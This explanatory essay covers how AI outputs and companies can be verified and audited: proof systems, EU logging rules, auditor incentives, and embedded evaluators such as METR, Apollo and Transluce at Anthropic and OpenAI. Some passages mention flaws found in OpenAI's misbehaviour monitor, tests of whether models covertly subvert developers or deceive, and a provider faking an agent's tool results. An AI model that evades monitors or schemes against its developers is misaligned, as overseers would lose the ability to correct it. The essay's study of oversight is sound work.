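The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an agent usually reads. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling, so the model as companies normally run it may reply differently. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to use the system in its products.

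Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random samples of the real computation. If a share d of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching at least one bad piece is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

If half the computation is wrong, 20 samples miss the error about once in a million attempts. If only 1% is wrong, they miss it 82% of the time. Song's default setting uses 315 samples, because a dishonest supplier could retry in private until the samples missed the bad pieces. Even then, it guarantees detection only when at least half the computation is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would make proving about 6.6 times as much work. Proving a reply from a very small model already took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving about one reply in 100. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and parts of the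 security argument remain unproven.

Song's proof also covers the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, so a supplier couldn't secretly replace them. But most such proofs cover only the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a malicious provider could also fake the results of an agent's tools. Even if the model runs correctly, the agent might then conclude that an invoice was due because a false search result confirmed the delivery.

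These proofs are mostly unnecessary for the payments rule. The layer applies fixed rules to a few fields, so an auditor can rerun its decision in a fraction of a second, whichever model wrote the request. The proofs take a lot of computation and are more useful for claims about the model itself, such as when an evaluator wants to confirm that the public is getting the model the evaluator tested.

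### Who must keep logs in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer for the logs it controls. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

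These duties don't apply yet. After this year's amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside both groups. Without a legal duty, a company may keep very few records. noze notes that Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, doesn't log calls to a model unless the customer turns logging on.

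Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access, on a reasoned request, to the logs the provider controls, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. Neither article gives a bank or a customer the right to read the logs.

The Act also doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, and Zhao observes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may specify some of this, but the European standard on logging was still awaiting approval in September 2026. The wholesaler's bank would therefore have to ask for contract terms such as an hourly fingerprint of the log and the right to compare the log with the bank's own list of transfers.

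## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The right to compare the log with the list of transfers is of little use to a bank that has nobody to do it. The bank would more likely ask the wholesaler for a report from an outside auditor, who reads the log, compares it with the bank's list and sends test invoices through the layer. The wholesaler chooses and pays this auditor, and may hire someone else next year if the auditor reports that the payments manager suspended the €10,000 rule for ten minutes.

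### When an honest report pays

Let V be the profit from future business that an auditor expects to lose by writing an honest adverse report. If the auditor writes a false favourable report instead, someone discovers this with probability d, and the auditor then loses P in fines, lawsuits and departing clients. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest when

d × P > V.

With V = $50,000 and P = $500,000, d must exceed 10%. If the client also buys consulting, V might be $200,000, and d would have to exceed 40%. If people discover only one false report in 100, P would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the original $50,000. A small audit firm might not have that much, and a fine larger than its assets wouldn't deter it any further.

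Most proposals to make auditors more independent change one of these terms.

| Reform | Term it changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client assigns the auditor | Lowers V | The client can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | Lowers V | The fee doesn't depend on the findings |
| Auditors may not sell consulting to audit clients | Lowers V | The auditor has less business to lose |
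| A second team repeats some of the tests | Raises d | Its results may contradict a false report |
| Whistleblowers have a safe person to tell | Raises d | Staff often know when a report is wrong |
| A regulator can fine auditors or take away their licence | Raises P | A discovered lie costs more |
| Accurate auditors earn a bonus | Raises P | A discovered lie forfeits the bonus |

Because the formula multiplies d by P, a heavy penalty has no effect if nobody ever checks. The formula leaves out the cost of testing, which an auditor saves by inventing the results, so the expected penalty has to exceed V plus that saving.

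### An experiment with polluting factories

The Indian state of Gujarat had an audit system with heavy penalties and almost no checking. From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The regulator could strip an auditor of certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

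Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

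- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

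Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants had really been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

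Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. This result also counts against a pessimistic theory in psychology, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial.

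The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clearer for water than for air. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

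The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think those high readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the effect, because the same plants received all of them. In terms of the formula, V fell while d and P rose. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would fail on their own. With a fixed fee but no repeat visits, a plant could pay the auditor on the side. With repeat visits but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution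 under the new system jumped when the bonus began, after falling through the first year. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the leaders of Gujarat's pollution regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat visits in 2012, and introduced the first two in January 2015, once the court had agreed. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. But in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports, and no one was repeating the measurements on site. Gujarat had adopted the reforms that lower V but not the one that most directly raises d. An auditor who no longer fears losing a client can still accept cash for a clean report, and the experiment provides no estimate of how often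 that happens without repeat visits. 3ie adds that the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on similar schemes but changed nothing.

A second team could repeat a test of the wholesaler's layer even more easily than a chimney reading, since it would only have to resend the same invoices. It would have more trouble checking a judgement that an AI company's safeguards are adequate, because two honest assessors might disagree.

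### An auditor on the payroll

Internal auditors seem to be in the worst position, because they have only one employer, while an outside auditor who offends one client still has others. For an internal auditor, V may be a whole salary and the next promotion. Companies have internal auditors anyway because they give the board information it would struggle to get from anyone else.

The usual way to organise this is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The scheme for finance in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* has the same structure. At the wholesaler, the payments team would be the first line, the risk department the second and internal audit the third. Internal audit takes no part in daily operations and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

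Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. If the wholesaler's head of risk reports that the layer stopped all 200 test invoices, the head of internal audit can tell the board how easy those tests were.

Schuett argues that AI companies need an internal audit department for similar reasons. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it and want to release it, so an internal auditor could sit in when they discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, since a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An engineer who feared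 retaliation could report a concern to internal audit without taking secrets outside the company. When Schuett wrote, public information suggested that none of the leading developers had an internal audit department.

An internal auditor can also find things that an outsider would probably miss. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside evaluators mostly test specific capabilities and safeguards, and rarely examine how a company uses its models internally before release. Internal auditors can, in principle, read incident records and code, interview staff, and examine who approved a release or used an override. At OpenAI, for example, an internal auditor could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue after the June alert. Internal auditors also work at the company all year. Gomez and colleagues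 cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would have to cover about three releases.

The same access makes internal auditors dependent. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that staying independent is a constant struggle. Reporting to the board helps when executives are hiding something from the directors, but much less when the directors want the model released, because the auditor then has nobody else to report to. Outsiders may never see the findings. Schuett therefore considers outside auditors an important complement and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

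A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal audits. Gomez and colleagues expect this to raise fewer doubts about independence but to expose more secrets. They favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The EU's Code of Practice requires AI companies that sign it to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets the company choose who.

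Internal audit may also make outside auditors more honest. An outside auditor takes a greater risk by signing a false report if employees have already documented the truth, because one of them might reveal it. Internal audit therefore raises d for the outside auditor, even if its reports stay inside the company.

### Financial auditing after Enron

The longest experience with client-chosen auditors comes from financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

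The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act set up a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them, which should raise both d and P. It also lowered V by banning auditors from selling eight types of other services, by Duh and colleagues' count, to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this. Companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

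Researchers can't easily tell whether fees make these auditors lenient, because they can't remeasure a company's accounts as the colleges remeasured the chimneys. Many instead study going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a client may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings because they alarm lenders. If fees make auditors lenient, companies that pay their auditors more for services other than auditing should receive fewer warnings.

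Some studies have found that higher fees for other services went with fewer warnings. Biswas, Griffin and Lont report this in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* for the period around the Act, and Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange report it for financially distressed companies in Australia. But fewer warnings need not mean worse audits. Accounting firms have long argued that consulting teaches them about a client, and an auditor who knows a company well might raise fewer false alarms.

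*Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* largely avoids this problem by examining only companies that later went bankrupt, for which a warning would have been justified. Among 203 such companies between 2002 and 2013, it found no significant relationship between fees for other services and how likely the auditor was to warn. This is a more convincing test, although a sample this size could miss a modest effect.

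The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effect may have been brief. An earlier study had found that by 2003 auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to the clients whose fees they depended on most, which suggested that they had become more cautious. In *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, Kao, Li and Zhang extended the data to 2011 and found little association between fee dependence and warnings after 2003. They concluded that the caution was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. Their result also doesn't show that auditors went easy on valuable clients in the later years, since that would have made warnings to those clients less likely.

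Congress had little evidence to go on. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando note that earlier research had found few signs that investors valued information about how much auditors depended on consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie's claim that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards management is therefore too strong, at least for going-concern opinions.

Credit ratings provide better evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

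The mixed results for accountants are consistent with the large effect in Gujarat. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and a valuable reputation, so one client's fees may be small compared with what a scandal would cost. A Gujarati auditor who invented a reading risked almost nothing. Organisations that assess AI fall in between, but on V they are closer to the Gujarati auditors. Many are small, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An assessor with four equally valuable clients would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one and that client left.

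### Paying assessors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay assessors in place of the companies being assessed. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 this spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set the criteria for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

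One objection is that competitors who pool money and agree on common arrangements may break antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help with this. It would help less with the contributors' shared interests, because although no single company could dismiss a strict assessor, several could threaten to stop paying if the fund kept choosing strict ones. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. A legal duty to undergo an audit would not be enough, as Gujarat's original court order shows.

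The fund would also need a way to decide which evaluators to trust. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad pointed out that there was no clear framework for identifying which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring evaluators to have a record of testing AI systems. That seems reasonable, but the organisations with the longest records are often those AI companies have already chosen to work with.

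Rotating assessors limits how friendly they can become with a company, but an assignment may end just as the assessor has learned enough to ask good questions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years when learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does with a company's accounts. An AI company's internal systems probably take at least as long to understand.

The most serious difficulty is that auditors depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside audits of AI companies, warns that an auditor may believe it needs to report favourable findings to get future work or keep its access. A fund can guarantee the fee, but the company still decides who may examine its unreleased models. For a research organisation, that access may be worth more than the money, so V can be large even for an unpaid evaluator. The payment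 terms of the agreements that AI companies signed with evaluators in 2026 therefore show only part of what the evaluators could lose.

Auditors may also own shares in the company they audit or hope to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no shares directly in that company, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, though it lets readers of the report take it into account. A ban on later employment at the company would go further, but it might discourage the few people qualified to do the work.

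Finally, a fund lowers V without raising d. An assessor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being checked could run a few easy tests and keep the rest of the money. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", which requires review by a second person, but they don't explain how the fund would apply it. The fund could have another assessor repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

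## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

A second assessor can repeat a test only if the company lets it in. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside auditors whose staff work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. If the wholesaler did the same, its auditor would have a desk near the payments team and access to the log. She could ask the payments manager the same afternoon why the €10,000 rule had been off for ten minutes.

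Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions, and the public then has to rely on their judgement.

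Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. No law required either company to make this commitment. Both later signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors.

Evaluators had accepted weaker terms earlier in the year. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason, so a company that expected a bad result could have left before METR published anything. Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

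### The terms of four arrangements

The first trial of deeper access took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine the internal system that monitors OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. The news outlet CNA reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI then said it had fixed them, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

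Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

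| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One researcher from each | Six | Six | Team members approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Three weeks, July to August | From October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal code and documentation | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
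| Payment | METR takes none | None | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Direct, under Anthropic's general plan for embedded evaluators | Researchers who can provide context | A point of contact for disputes; the terms don't mention interviews |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
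| Right to disclose limits | No independent right to disclose redactions | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report refused access and restrictions that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can screen Transluce's evaluators for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are reasonable, since an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival, but OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a capable critic. In his summary of Apollo's terms, Mowshowitz doesn't mention payment or say whether OpenAI approves Apollo's staff. CNA and NDTV don't say whether METR's staff needed approval.

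Apollo's terms include an unusual rule about conversations with employees. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a misunderstanding. But when Apollo requests an attestation, the company learns what somebody said, and on a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. Some employees may therefore tell Apollo less.

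Transluce has a stricter limit on what it can publish. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released models. The published findings could omit the most important ones, because a company's most capable models may be in use internally for months before release. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

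The first trial also shows how quickly findings can go out of date. METR and Redwood examined the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a general summary on 22 October, ten weeks after they left. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators never intended the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public. That was sensible for a first attempt, but outsiders still don't know how well the current system works.

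### What readers can infer from a redacted report

The right to disclose redactions may seem like a technicality, but it can change how much a favourable report is worth. Suppose one assessment in five uncovers a serious problem, and the company gets half of these problems removed from the public version. If evaluators can't mention redactions, the reports with a hidden problem look the same as the reports with no problem. The probability that a clean-looking report hides one is

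0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

Now suppose evaluators can flag any redaction that affected their conclusions, and always do. A clean report without a flag then means they found no serious problem. A report with a flag is harder to interpret, because companies also have innocent reasons to remove evidence. If companies remove evidence in a quarter of the cases without a serious problem, the probability that a flagged report conceals one is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a flag can give readers useful information without revealing any secret.

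Readers can't tell from the flag what the problem is, so an evaluator also needs the right to state its conclusion even when it can't give the evidence. METR has this right at Anthropic, since the company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR had to bargain for such terms. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

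### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR examined these questions in a separate study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded arrangement and overlapped with it in October. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. The team also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

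The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

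METR's overall conclusion was more cautious. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, and that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

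METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant. METR considered this percentage very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would slow progress in the next twelve months, but its view of such obstacles changed several times during the study.

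Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. If AI made people 12 times as fast at a share f of their work and no faster at the rest, their overall speed would increase by a factor of

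1/((1 − f) + f/12).

With f at about 55%, the factor is only 2. This doesn't show that the employees were right, but a reader who saw only their answers could easily misjudge how fast the company was moving.

Anthropic's own documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Under a rule like the one in Transluce's agreement, METR might have had to leave those models out of its published estimate.

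### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could also publish a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

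METR and Anthropic largely agree about what happened. METR says the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, accepts that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR describes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full.

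McCandlish's argument is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its speed, publishing the method would greatly help its rivals. But the same reasoning could justify removing almost any evidence about how a leading company works, and only METR and Anthropic can judge whether each redaction was necessary. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check METR's interpretation without revealing the method to anyone else. This would be valuable because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team had some disagreements.

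The redactions did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had also found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

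Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, so METR didn't lose the future work that an auditor puts at risk with an honest adverse report. This is encouraging, but METR is unusually well known and doesn't depend on fees, and dropping it would have embarrassed a company that was calling for more outside scrutiny.

### A doubling that the company has to judge

METR's estimate is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which can be triggered if the rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

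Whether she is right depends partly on how the condition is worded. If the rate has doubled and AI is the main cause, the condition seems to hold. If AI alone has to account for the whole doubling, METR's central figures fall slightly short, because 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 gives a rate of 1.8. With the same 80%, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give 1.24 to 2.6. That range extends too far on both sides of a doubling for the evidence to settle the dispute.

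Anthropic decides which reading applies, and McCandlish promised in his response to METR that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. The answer will also help determine whether Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report. METR can't declare that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though it can publish an estimate that makes a crossing awkward to deny.

### Three tiers of access at Anthropic

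METR has better terms than Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR is in this tier.

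SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period makes sense when the information could help someone build a weapon. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote it. A separate body could make that decision, using criteria Anthropic published in advance.

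Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may be large enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's fees, but an adverse finding about Claude could also hurt its sales of services that use Claude. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. METR meets that standard much more easily than Accenture does.

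### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It gives five conditions for credible evaluations:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company. They control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
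2. The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. The company can't retaliate against unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or through the evaluator's funding.
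5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they have an interest in better terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain. The table compares the four arrangements with the letter.

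| Condition | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly met: they agreed to publish only a summary | Largely met | Partly met: some statements need OpenAI's attestation | Partly met: no results on internal-only models |
| Several viewpoints | Two organisations in one exercise | Others have less access | One of four organisations | One of four organisations |
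| Transparency | Not met | Largely met | Partly met | Partly met |
| No retaliation | METR has no fee to lose | METR has no fee to lose | — | No fee to lose, but no published legal protection |
| Privileged access | Not met | Nearly met | Not met | Not met |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, but it falls short on access. The Forum allows companies to withhold customer data, but Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture. An evaluator can study a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture, but might need to know it to judge whether a design change has made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Redactions could also limit transparency, even if they are meant to be "narrowly defined". Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the separate study of its research. The embedded arrangement has stricter rules on redaction, and METR's first reports under it will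 show how much difference those rules make.

An evaluator doesn't meet the fourth condition just by refusing payment. METR is funded by donations, so Anthropic can't cut its budget, but Anthropic could still give it less access next year. Transluce has the same problem, because it hopes to do a more complete assessment of OpenAI in early 2027 and the two organisations haven't settled the details. A multi-year contract, or a right to finish an assessment once it has begun, would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please the company.

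A long list of evaluators isn't enough to meet the second condition. METR took part in the summer pilot, works inside Anthropic and will assess OpenAI's models under one of the November agreements. If its methods miss a problem, that problem could go unnoticed at both companies, much as one faulty test scenario from Irregular defeated the containment for several companies. OpenAI's choice of evaluators could reduce this risk. Apollo will assess OpenAI's claim that strong tests don't induce its models to subvert their developers, while Transluce will examine the quality of the company's alignment tests. If Apollo relied on a test that Transluce considered weak, readers could learn from the disagreement, provided both could publish it.

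### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's November agreement covers two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will be able to examine versions of the model from different stages of training, records of its behaviour and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. The second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring again, though the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement on it.

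Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an organisation that helps build a safeguard is poorly placed to judge it afterwards, just as an internal auditor shouldn't set the payment limit.

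### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

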